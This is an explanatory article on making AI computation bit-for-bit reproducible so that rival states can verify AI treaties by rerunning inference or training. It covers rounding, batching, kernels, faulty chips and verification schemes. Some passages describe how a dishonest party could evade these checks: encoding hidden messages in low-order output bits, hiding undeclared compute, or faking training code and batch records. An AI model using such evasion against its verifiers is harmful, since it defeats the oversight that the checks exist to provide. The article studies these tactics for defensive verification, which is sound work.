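# Reproducible and Deterministic AI Computation as a Basis for Mutual Checking

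## What is mutual checking by rerunning?

Mutual checking by rerunning is a way for parties that distrust each other to verify a computation. They agree on the computation in full detail, each party runs it on its own machines, and they compare the results. A rerun is a second execution of the computation to check the first. Researchers have proposed the method for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), where the computation is the training or use of an AI model.

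Suppose two rival states, State A and State B, have signed a treaty that limits what certain facilities may do. One of these facilities, in State A, produces daily logs of deliveries, power readings, door records and computing jobs. The logs are too long for inspectors to read, so both states adopt the same AI model to label each day's logs "consistent" or "inconsistent" with the treaty. Each state runs the model in its own territory, because if only State A ran it, State B would have to believe whatever State A reported, and if only State B ran it, State A would fear a false accusation.

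### What the computation consists of

The model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and code that combines them with an input. Models often have many billions of weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on a huge body of text, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. Inference means running the trained model on a new input without changing the weights. The daily check of the logs needs only inference.

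The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed list. It uses the tokens in the log to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Sampling picks one of these, usually with a pseudo-random number generator. This program produces numbers that look random but depend only on a starting value called the seed, so two parties with the same generator and seed get the same numbers. They can also avoid random numbers by always choosing the most probable token.

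Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of multiplications and additions at once. This parallel work can change the last digits of a result even when nobody has cheated.

The last component is the hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. Designers choose the formula so that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Two states can therefore check whether they hold the same weights by hashing their copies and comparing the results, without sending each other the file.

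### From the specification to the comparison

The two states first write down the agreed specification, a full description of what they will compute, covering the weights, code, numerical precision, order of operations, random seeds and inputs. A large model needs a surprisingly detailed specification. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, obtained identical bits from repeated runs after fixing the chip product, the software versions, the number format and the way several chips divided the work. The number of requests that the chips processed together also had to match. Most of these details stay the same for months. The number of requests changes all the time, but recording it takes only one extra integer for each pass through the model.

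A rerun also depends on its inputs, which come from logs that State A's facility writes and that State A could edit before handing them over. A commitment limits this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that a commitment is a hash that fixes data now so that the owner can reveal the data later and prove that nothing has changed. If the facility sends State B a hash of each hour's log at the end of that hour, State A can no longer rewrite the log afterwards without detection, but it can still write false entries in the first place. To reduce that risk, State B has to observe something for itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such an arrangement for data centres, in which the checking party captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out, and the operator must later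 show that its declared work corresponds to that traffic.

Each state then runs the model on its own chips and records the output, including the probabilities behind the final word. Each state hashes its record together with its own name and a long random number, and sends the hash to the other. The states wait until both hashes have arrived before revealing what went into them. They can then compare the records, or plain hashes of the records, directly. If they read their answers to each other instead, whoever went second could copy. Hashing the answer alone would not prevent this, because there are only two possible words, and State B could hash both to see which one State A had sent.

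If the records match, both states have the same result from the same specification. A match does not show whether the model judged the logs correctly.

If the results do not match, the states have to find out why, since cheating is only one possible cause. The easiest first step is for both states to repeat the run, which eliminates most mismatches caused by temporary hardware faults. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of memory errors, one that found up to one error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to thirty. At those rates, ten thousand chips running for a month would have at most about 0.2 such errors, and a log check that takes a few chips a few minutes would almost never encounter one. A state that blamed mismatches on cosmic rays every week would therefore soon lose credibility. However,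 these figures cover only temporary memory errors, and AI chips also fail in other ways.

If the mismatch persists after a repeat run, the states can compare their specifications item by item (a different software version is a likely cause) and then trace the disagreement to a particular step of the calculation. Some cases may still be ambiguous. For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity: requesting clarification, conducting a focused investigation, making narrow use of more intrusive checks, temporarily pausing the computing cluster, and imposing partial penalties.

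### When both sides hold the model, and when one side keeps it secret

The treaty example is the easy case because both states hold the weights and can read the code. The literature calls the party that claims to have run a computation the prover and the party that checks the claim the verifier. When the states share a model, each is prover and verifier at once, which Harack and colleagues expect some agreements to require. State B can compute the answer itself, so it does not strictly need State A's. Exchanging answers, however, produces a verdict that neither state can later disown and gives each a chance to discover that its own machines are faulty or that someone has tampered with them.

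Scher and Thiergart (2024) make the proposal closest to this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They suggest that rivals who would not admit each other's experts might jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both trust to test a sensitive model and report only the result. They say its viability depends on whether it can be competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate.

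In the secret-model setting, the prover has a model that it will not hand over, for commercial or military reasons. It claims that a particular output came from this model on a particular input, or that particular weights came from a particular training run. Cankaya writes the claim as f(x) = y. The verifier wants to recompute f(x) and check whether the result is y, but is not allowed to take away a copy of f.

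The usual answer is to rerun the computation somewhere that both sides control. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and guards the chips of a small "trusted cluster", while the prover supervises its use and restricts what information leaves it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces the idea of a neutral, jointly trusted cluster to Yonadav Shavit. He preferred it to zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, because they require too much computation at this scale. The rerun could also take place in a sealed region inside a chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how current chips can run jointly reviewed code on inputs that each party keeps private, but warns that this confidentiality is unlikely to withstand every state-level attacker.

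Secrecy also makes a successful rerun weaker evidence. In the shared setting both states chose the code together, but in the secret setting the prover writes the declaration and can write a false one that reproduces perfectly. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that performs no training and overwrites the weights with values computed beforehand, so a rerun yields the declared weights. They therefore ask that a declaration be faithful, meaning that running it gives the claimed result, and unique, meaning that nobody could feasibly have produced it without doing the declared work. Rerunning tests faithfulness. For uniqueness they propose extra constraints, such as a verifiably random starting point and order of the training data, but they say it is unclear which constraints would be enough.

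### Three standards of sameness

"The same result" can mean three things. Under the strictest standard, the two outputs must be identical bit for bit. A computation that meets this standard every time, on every machine in scope, is bitwise reproducible. A tolerance check is looser and allows the outputs to differ by less than a set amount. Under the third standard, only the final decision must match, which here is the word "consistent" or "inconsistent".

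Meeting one of these standards does not always mean meeting the next. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Each state's model computes a probability for "consistent" and outputs that word if the probability is above one half. The tolerance is 0.001.

| State A | State B | Equal bits | Within tolerance | Same decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9312045 | 0.9312045 | yes | yes | yes |
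| 0.9312045 | 0.9312051 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.9312045 | 0.7020118 | no | no | yes |
| 0.5000003 | 0.4999998 | no | yes | no |

Diplomats who look only at the verdict would accept the third row, but the large gap suggests that the states did not run the same model. In the fourth row, a difference in the seventh decimal place, far inside the tolerance, changes the verdict from compliance to violation. A treaty that relied on tolerance or on decisions would need a rule for such borderline days, while a treaty that required equal bits would not.

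The standards also differ in what the parties have to show each other. Hashes can show whether the bits or the final word are the same, but not whether two numbers agree within a tolerance, because nearly equal numbers have unrelated hashes. Someone must see the numbers themselves. This is a minor problem between states that share a model, but if the model is secret, the comparison has to happen somewhere protected, as the rerun does.

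*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about customers of companies that keep their models private, combines two of the standards. The customer's software recomputes a block of the training or inference inside a sealed environment. It uses hashes to confirm that the stored data are intact, and checks that the arithmetic is right to within a tolerance. The paper treats the tolerance as essential because different hardware and software give slightly different numbers.

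Cankaya objects to tolerances where the prover is a rival state that will cheat whenever detection is unlikely. Such a prover could encode secret messages in the last digits of outputs, or change the software to fit in unreported work, and blame the discrepancy on rounding. Requiring results to match bit for bit removes that excuse, because any difference is a failure. The objection has force because innocent differences are not always tiny. In Cankaya's tests, major updates of a software library shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, and a tolerance wide enough to accept those shifts would also allow a good deal of cheating. But exact matching is only available to parties who can specify the computation completely, and a company's ordinary customers usually cannot.

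### Reruns in proposals for AI agreements

Three long reports from 2024 and 2025 describe how states might verify agreements on AI, and they rely on reruns to quite different degrees.

Scher and Thiergart would use reruns mainly to check a data centre's records of its computation. The data centre would keep a registry of everything its chips did, with enough detail to repeat it, and a verifier with far fewer chips would rerun small pieces in a mutually trusted data centre. If enough of the registry checks out, the operator can argue that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, however, so a run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> operations may really have taken 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a cheat could hide work in the gap. Scher and Thiergart would also use reruns to confirm safety test results that a developer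 reports about itself and, for a subset of requests, what an automatic filter on a deployed model had flagged. They rate partial rerunning as of medium feasibility, one to five years away. A serious drawback is that the verifier's machines need access to code and weights, which a government may by then guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

Baker and colleagues propose reruns as one part of a larger verification scheme, to check whether declared work happened as declared. The verifier would repeat the training between a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring snapshots of the weights, or repeat inference on a random sample of requests. Power meters and other sensors would be used to look for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues expect only approximate agreement for training but consider exact replication of inference feasible by relatively simple means, such as recording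 the seeds and rerunning whole groups of requests together.

In Harack and colleagues' main scheme, software examines the prover's records and need not repeat the computation. The prover's data centre produces commitments to its data and code as it works. The prover later reveals the originals inside a neutral data centre, where the software tests them against the rules. Harack and colleagues discuss exact replication in a footnote about a prover who smuggles information out in the least significant bits of its outputs. They call noise-free replication possible but perhaps difficult.

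Later work has begun to quantify what reruns contribute. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest hidden computation that a record of power use cannot exclude, as a fraction of the declared machine's capacity. For Nvidia's A100 chips the worst case was 1.16, so power records alone were not enough to rule out hidden work exceeding the declared machine's full capacity. The figure fell to 0.059 under the tightest conditions they considered, which let the verifier rerun the declared work at the operating point it had observed.

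## Why do identical inputs give different outputs?

Two honest parties can run the same model on the same input and still get different outputs. Most of these differences begin with rounding. Computers round the result of almost every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. AI software changes that order for reasons unrelated to the input. Random sampling and faulty chips also cause differences.

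### Rounding and the order of addition

AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The bfloat16 format, common in AI, keeps 8 significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The number 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256.

In bfloat16, the sum of 256, 1 and 1 depends on the order of addition. Adding from left to right gives 256, because 256 + 1 rounds to 256 each time. Adding the ones first gives 1 + 1 = 2 and then 256 + 2 = 258, which bfloat16 can hold exactly.

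The reduction order is the order in which a program adds many numbers into one. A large model computes huge numbers of sums, each with thousands of terms. Chips reduce rounding error by keeping the running total in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits and rounding to bfloat16 at the end. But the 32-bit format also rounds, so 16,777,216 + 1 + 1, added from left to right, gives 16,777,216, just as 256 + 1 + 1 gives 256 in bfloat16. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

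### From one bit to a different text

Before a model outputs a token, it scores every candidate, and the highest score means the highest probability. Suppose the score of "consistent" is the sum 256 + 1 + 1, and the score of "inconsistent" is exactly 256. If the chip adds the ones first, "consistent" has the higher score, 258. If it adds from left to right, rounding drops each 1 and the two words tie at 256. Software that breaks ties by taking the earlier entry in its token list may then output "inconsistent".

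In a real model, the numbers pass through dozens of layers, and small differences can grow along the way. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs on the same question. One gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. The other gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the first continued with "know" and the second with "have". The model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so from then on the two runs had different text as input.

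Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion weights under twelve setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes long chains of reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, its text diverged between setups for over 90 percent of the problems in bfloat16, but for only 2.2 percent in 32-bit arithmetic.

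On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the same model's accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve setups. This figure, often repeated as nine points, is the largest in the study and comes from a test of 30 problems, where a single answer is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 test, the model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. These figures measure differences between setups, not between repeated runs of one setup. Models that answered without long reasoning had standard deviations under 2 points on AIME'24. If the two states chose a model that writes pages of reasoning before it labels a log, rounding would have many more chances to change the verdict.

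### Additions in order of arrival

A popular explanation for these differences is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which makes the reduction order unpredictable too. This does happen with atomic additions, which let many cores add their numbers to one shared total. The hardware guarantees that every number is added, but not in what order, so the result can depend on which core finishes first. A computation is deterministic if repeating it on the same machine under the same conditions gives the same bits, and atomic additions can make a computation nondeterministic.

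Inference rarely uses atomic additions, however, and according to Thinking Machines Lab, inference with a typical language model uses none. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical. The cores still worked in parallel, but each had a fixed share of the work. Programs that split one sum between cores can also combine the parts in a fixed order, with little loss of speed.

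Tests Cankaya published in June 2026 mostly support this. They covered models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, usually with texts of about 10,000 tokens, in unmodified software with no special settings for determinism. When the conditions were fixed, repeated runs matched, even on different physical cards of the same chip model.

The exceptions were some models with integer weights. Developers often store weights as small integers to save memory, and a kernel (a small program that runs one operation on the chip) converts them back to floating-point numbers during the calculation. Some of these kernels use atomic additions. In one integer format, Qwen 3 8B gave different probabilities on repeated runs with the exllama kernel and identical ones with the marlin kernel. An agreed specification can avoid this problem by naming the kernel.

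Training is more prone to such differences because some common kernels that compute weight updates use atomic additions. Cankaya notes that deterministic alternatives exist and leading developers already prefer them.

### Batch size and the choice of kernel

Users of AI services get different answers to the same question, even with greedy decoding. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and received 80 distinct texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

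The outputs differed because the batch size varied. A server batches requests that arrive at about the same time, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, whose result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch, and all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that batching was the cause, since work would have arrived at the cores randomly in both experiments.

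Batch size affects the result because it changes how a chip divides its work. A matrix multiplication fills a grid of outputs, each of which is a sum of many products. The usual kernel cuts the grid into tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes every sum in that tile in full. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 outputs makes 64 tiles of 128 by 128. Nvidia's H100 chip has 132 cores, so more than half would sit idle. To use them, the software can switch to a kernel that splits each sum between cores. For a sum of 4,096 products, one core might add the first 2,048 and another the rest, before the kernel combines the two totals. This groups the same numbers differently, as with 256 + 1 + 1. The batch size sets the number of rows in the grid, so one extra request can trigger the switch.

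Outsiders cannot easily predict which kernel will run. Nvidia's main matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses a kernel based on the matrices' dimensions, using rules that Nvidia keeps secret, as Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. Other libraries handle attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others. *Detent* (2026) counts 332,464 possible kernel configurations in a single attention library on one generation of GPUs. Depending on the configuration, that library can split a sum into 2 to 256 parts.

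In Cankaya's tests, only the number of other requests in the batch affected the output, not their content. A verifier could therefore fill the rest of the batch with dummy text of the same shape and would not need other users' private requests. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave identical results. If a server reads some prompts and generates text for other requests in the same pass, the record needs the status and length of each request as well as the batch size.

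*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) suggests that batch size matters little if the same kernels run. In its tests of Qwen3-8B, runs that processed 8 and 256 texts at once agreed on 99.3 percent of token probabilities when both used the same saved list of kernel choices. Software often makes such a list by timing several kernels and keeping the fastest, which is called autotuning. Two identical servers can therefore end up with different lists, so the agreed specification should include the list. Even with a shared list, the remaining 0.7 percent would fail a bit-for-bit comparison.

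### Cached work and multiple chips

Servers vary other things besides the batch. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, changed four conditions separately in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference programs, with the model Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. For each pair of runs they checked whether the scores of all possible next tokens matched bit for bit. These are the matches with default settings:

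| What changed between the runs | vLLM | SGLang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size and order of the batch | 177 of 296 | 156 of 296 |
| How the software cut up the prompt | 49 of 90 | 50 of 90 |
| Reading a text at once or generating it token by token | 53 of 384 | 59 of 384 |
| Reusing stored results or recomputing them | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

The last row concerns caching. Servers store their intermediate results for the beginning of a text and reuse them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by running eighty tasks, in which a model used software tools over several steps, one request at a time with greedy decoding and a fixed seed. Without reuse, every token and probability repeated exactly in all ten configurations. With the model Qwen2.5-7B in the program llama.cpp, reuse changed what the model did in 37.4 percent of tasks at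 16-bit precision and in 82.5 percent with 4-bit weights. When the experimenters restored the cache to the same state, the runs with reuse also repeated exactly. The server was deterministic, but its output depended on earlier requests that the current user could not see. Two states could avoid this by starting each daily check with an empty cache.

A large model also needs several chips, and how they divide the work can affect the output. Cankaya placed a model's layers on one, two or four GPUs and got identical bits, because each chip only passes finished results to the next. Dividing the sums within a layer is riskier, since the chips must then add up their partial totals. In training, thousands of chips do this over a network. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports that a failed network card or a change in bandwidth can alter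 the order of these additions. It also reports that moving a training job from 64 to 128 GPUs changed its measured error by more than a faulty GPU did. A verifier who reruns training on a smaller cluster would have to reproduce the original grouping of the sums.

Cankaya ranks the sources of difference roughly by size. The number format matters most, followed by the attention software and the chip model (chips of different designs add numbers in different orders). Batch size and the division of work within layers matter least. Software updates are hard to rank because their effects vary so much. Updating CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on A100 chips, while the larger jump from 11.8 to 12.1 caused the 1 to 5 percent shifts mentioned earlier.

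### Random seeds and expert routing

Parties that share a seed get the same random numbers but can still sample different words. Suppose the software outputs "consistent" whenever the random number is below that word's probability. If rounding makes the probability 0.7000 in one run and 0.6999 in the other, a random number of 0.69995 produces different words. This is unlikely for any one word, but it is more likely to happen at least once in a text of thousands of words.

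The random numbers themselves can also differ between runs. If several requests draw from one generator, the number each receives depends on how many the others have already drawn. *CoRun* (2026) describes a server that prevents this by keeping a separate sampling state for each request. In *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), every request includes the seed, sampling rule, GPU type and driver version so that others can replay it.

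Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which near-ties between experts can also change the output. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score almost the same, a difference in the last bit can send the token to another expert, which computes something quite different. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) confirms that small, meaningless noise changes routers' choices. Under fixed conditions there is no such noise, and Cankaya got identical bits from repeated runs of three of these models on texts of about 120,000 tokens.

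Some routers deliberately use the rest of the batch when choosing a token's experts. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), the router first gives each token its own best experts, then uses experts that other tokens in the batch have already activated. This speeds up inference, but it also makes the result depend on the content of other people's requests, so a verifier would need the whole batch and could not substitute dummy text. Other methods use the batch only during training. *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) does so to spread tokens evenly among the experts, and argues that routing at inference should depend on the input alone.

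### Chips that silently miscalculate

Sometimes outputs differ because a chip produces an incorrect result without raising any alarm, which is called silent data corruption. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happened to ByteDance's GPUs during training. Monitoring over 35 million GPU-hours detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. The true rate is probably slightly higher, since other checks found one more faulty GPU.

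Figures from other companies are similar. Zheng and colleagues cite Google, which sees silent corruption every one to two weeks in clusters of its own AI chips. They also cite Meta, which had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs and attributed about 1.4 percent of those failures to silent corruption, which is also about one case every eight days.

At these average rates, errors would still almost never occur during a short daily log check. But a few bad chips cause the errors, and all the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same GPUs, so a state that owned one of these chips could see errors repeatedly.

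Faulty chips are also hard to identify. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one faulty chip, and only one run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs and replayed the work that had exposed each fault. The worst GPU failed in every replay, and the best failed in about one in a hundred million. Whether an error appeared depended on the kernel, the number format and the size of the input numbers, so standard hardware tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs. Testing new chips would not solve the problem, since about 40 percent of the faults first appeared around a year after installation. Some errors were huge, but one GPU produced errors smaller than a thousandth, which a tolerance check might well accept.

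Faulty chips make a repeat run less conclusive after a mismatch. If a chip errs only occasionally, the repeat will probably match and the chip will stay in service. If it errs every time, the repeat may produce the same wrong answer and look like a genuine disagreement. Each state should therefore repeat the run on different chips of the same model, which should give identical bits if they are working properly.

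## How can runs on the same kind of chip be made identical?

Engineers can get identical bits from chips of the same model either by rewriting the kernels so that the reduction order never changes, or by leaving the kernels unchanged and recording everything that determines the order, so that a rerun can recreate it. Rewriting usually makes the model slower, though by less than it did in 2025. Recording adds almost no overhead, but one missing detail can prevent the rerun from matching the original.

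The two states can take a shortcut by processing each daily log in a batch of one. Gond, Kamath and colleagues warn in *LLM-42* that giving up flexible batching severely reduces the amount of work a server can do. The loss hardly matters for one log a day, but it is serious for a company or government that serves many users at once and must later reproduce a few of its outputs.

### Kernels that never change the order

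Most operations in a model act on each number separately, so other requests in the batch cannot affect their results. Thinking Machines Lab therefore had to change only the three operations that add many numbers together: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

To normalize the list of numbers that represents a token, the kernel squares the numbers, averages the squares, and divides each number by the square root of that average. Normally one core adds up all the squares for a token. When there are fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel splits this sum across cores. The simplest batch-invariant kernel never splits it, so some cores sit idle when the batch is small, but such a batch finishes quickly anyway.

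For matrix multiplication, the lab used one kernel configuration for every batch size instead of switching between several. This also keeps the hardware instruction that multiplies small blocks of numbers the same, which matters because different instructions can add in different orders. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so small batches run much more slowly. Overall, the lab's version was about 20 percent slower than Nvidia's cuBLAS library.

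Attention is the hardest of the three, because the sum for each token runs over all the tokens before it, and servers process those tokens in varying pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a server has 80 tokens in its cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs four, so the sum is grouped differently. The lab solved this by writing the new tokens into the cache first and then treating everything as one sequence.

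Attention kernels also have to split long sums between cores, since otherwise a single request with a long text would leave most of the chip idle. The usual kernel splits a sum into just enough parts to keep the cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250 on a quiet server and two parts of 500 on a busy one. The batch-invariant kernel uses a fixed part size instead. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

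### What the rewritten kernels cost

The first version was slow, though Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into speed. The lab used the model Qwen3-8B to generate 1,000 short texts on one GPU, which took 26 seconds with the normal vLLM software and 55 seconds with the new kernels. A better attention kernel reduced the time to 42 seconds, still 62 percent longer than normal.

Later in September 2025, developers added the kernels to SGLang. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 percent across two attention libraries. With a third, the slowdown was 45 to 55 percent. LMSYS presents the average as an improvement on the earlier 62 percent, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because its tests used different software and much longer texts. In 50 trials with prompts that shared a long beginning,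 the normal software produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced only one.

The SGLang developers also had to change how the server cuts up long prompts. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive and the server can process 8,192 tokens at a time. Normally it would process the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so where it cut the second would depend on the length of the first. In deterministic mode, the server cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

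By April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for training and inference, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its attention kernel normally gives each sequence to one core. With 140 equally long sequences on 132 cores, the last eight would need a second round that left 124 cores idle. For that round, DeepSeek wrote a second kernel that spreads each sequence over several cores but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. The company also replaced cuBLAS with its own library and stopped splitting sums in most matrix multiplications. It says that, with other optimizations, its matrix multiplication kernels match or beat the standard split version in most major cases.

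DeepSeek calls the overhead of batch-invariant text generation negligible, though its description of the kernels gives no percentage. Results from Yang and colleagues make the claim more believable. They changed a compiler so that it always adds numbers as a balanced tree, first in pairs, then in pairs of those sums, and so on. For 1,024 numbers, the longest chain of additions is then 10 steps, compared with 1,023 when adding from left to right, so many additions can still run in parallel even though their order is fixed. On two Nvidia chips, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10 percent of the speed they had when the compiler could choose the order, and five of them ran faster.

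Developers have their own reasons to accept these drawbacks. DeepSeek wanted reproducible runs for debugging and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own outputs. Thinking Machines Lab found that such training could collapse when the software that generates the outputs and the software that trains the model on them produce slightly different numbers. A treaty might therefore be able to use kernels that companies already run.

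Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels impose a fixed overhead no matter how little of the work needs to be deterministic. This is a disadvantage for spot checks, because if the verifier chooses which requests to check only after the server has answered them, the server has to use the slower kernels for every request.

### Recording what fixes the order

Cankaya avoids this overhead by leaving the inference software unmodified. The prover instead records five things:

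- the chip model
- the exact weights, in the number format the server uses
- how the work is divided between chips, separately for reading prompts and generating text
- the versions of all relevant software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each pass through the model

The runs have to use exactly the same chip model, but they can use different cards of that model. Manufacturing defects do not make the runs differ, because Nvidia switches off defective cores so that every chip of a given product has the same number of working cores. For example, the full H100 design has 144 cores, and the common version has 132 working ones.

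The record is enough to reproduce the arithmetic only if no kernel uses atomic additions. The parties also have to record the sampling settings and seeds. Cankaya's list also omits results cached from earlier requests. Reusing them can change the output, so a complete record should state which ones the server reused.

Cankaya suggests that the prover hash the values in the model's last layer at the last token of a long text, instead of storing every intermediate number for the comparison. Nearly all the earlier calculations feed into those values, so an error almost anywhere would very probably change the hash. The verifier then recreates the recorded conditions on the same kind of chip, or imitates the chip's rounding in software, and compares hashes.

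Recording the version of the closed cuBLAS library does not reveal how it adds numbers. Yang and colleagues worked this out without seeing the source code and rebuilt the library's matrix multiplication in an open programming language. On the three Nvidia chips they tested, their version matched cuBLAS bit for bit, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. Rival states could therefore agree on code that both can read. Yang and colleagues also wrote a program that proves from the compiled code that two kernels will give the same bits. Software could then pick the fastest of several equivalent kernels without changing the result.

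### The trace that batch size leaves

A server with batch-invariant kernels does not need to record how many requests it batched together, but a rerun then cannot reveal a false batch size. Suppose a prover declares that it processed 32 requests together when it really processed 40 and hid eight. With ordinary kernels, the declared outputs would carry the rounding errors of a batch of 40, so a rerun with 32 would usually give different bits and reveal the false record. With batch-invariant kernels, the rerun would give the same bits and pass.

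Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement might require kernels whose output depends on something the verifier wants to check. DeepSeek's engineering makes reruns simpler, but it would be a disadvantage under such a rule.

The trace is an unreliable detector, however. In Cankaya's tests it disappeared when the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and during text generation some neighbouring batch sizes produced the same bits. A prover could also process its secret requests in a separate pass, leaving the declared outputs unchanged. A verifier worried about hidden work would still need power meters or other outside measurements, so losing the trace seems acceptable if batch-invariant kernels make honest reruns much more reliable.

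### Six obstacles and their remedies

Baker and colleagues identified six obstacles that could prevent two parties with the same model and inputs from replicating inference exactly. They concluded that fairly simple methods can remove all six.

| Obstacle | Remedy |
| --- | --- |
| The software uses random numbers | Record the seeds, and avoid generators that nobody can replay |
| A router chooses experts according to the whole batch | Rerun the whole batch |
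| Rounding errors depend on the order or precision of the arithmetic | Use integers with consistent precision, or fully deterministic computing systems |
| Numbers that are too large for their format give inconsistent results | Let them wrap around |
| The parties round in different ways | Adopt the same rounding procedure |
| The hardware makes errors | Repeat suspicious runs, monitor the chips, and use error-correcting memory |

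The fourth obstacle arises mainly when the parties switch to integers. An 8-bit integer can hold values from -128 to 127. If the chip caps results at 127, the result of 127 + 50 - 50 depends on the order of operations. Adding 50 first gives 127, and subtracting 50 then leaves 77, but computing 50 - 50 first gives 127. If the numbers wrap around instead, 127 + 50 becomes -79, and subtracting 50 wraps back to 127, so the order doesn't matter.

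The list is based on analysis and a literature review, and later experiments call for two revisions. Baker and colleagues thought using integers was the simplest way to prevent rounding differences, and quoted a Google employee who explained in 2021 that GPUs perform better with atomic additions. Cankaya's results suggest that parties with the same chips can usually keep floating-point arithmetic, because modern inference software has largely stopped using atomic additions. ByteDance's experience with faulty GPUs also shows that hardware errors are more troublesome than the list implies.

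### Tests of a commercial service

Alves and colleagues combined fixed-order kernels with a detailed record in EigenAI, a service that lets outsiders challenge an output and have it recomputed. They work for the company that sells it. Using Nvidia's H100 chips for all but the last comparison, they obtained these match rates:

| What changed between the runs | Identical outputs |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100% |
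| Number of GPUs in the same machine | 100% |
| Machine, with the same GPU model | 100% |
| Batch size, by up to 20 percent | 100% |
| GPU model, from A100 to H100 | 0% |

In the largest test, two machines ran 1,000 prompts that involved summarizing, reasoning and writing code. Across 10,000 runs, the hashes of the prompts, token scores and output tokens always matched. The outputs also stayed the same when other programs were competing for the GPUs.

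These results agree with Cankaya's, which came from different software and from a researcher with no stake in the service. The batch-size test is less convincing than the rest because the load on a busy server can vary by far more than 20 percent.

Alves and colleagues report that determinism slowed the complete system by only 1.8 percent. This may be partly because they built on llama.cpp. Its kernels for compressed weights already added numbers in a fixed order, so the team had less to rewrite than Thinking Machines Lab. Some outputs changed between runs during testing because of faulty memory, and turning on error correction fixed this.

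### What current software guarantees

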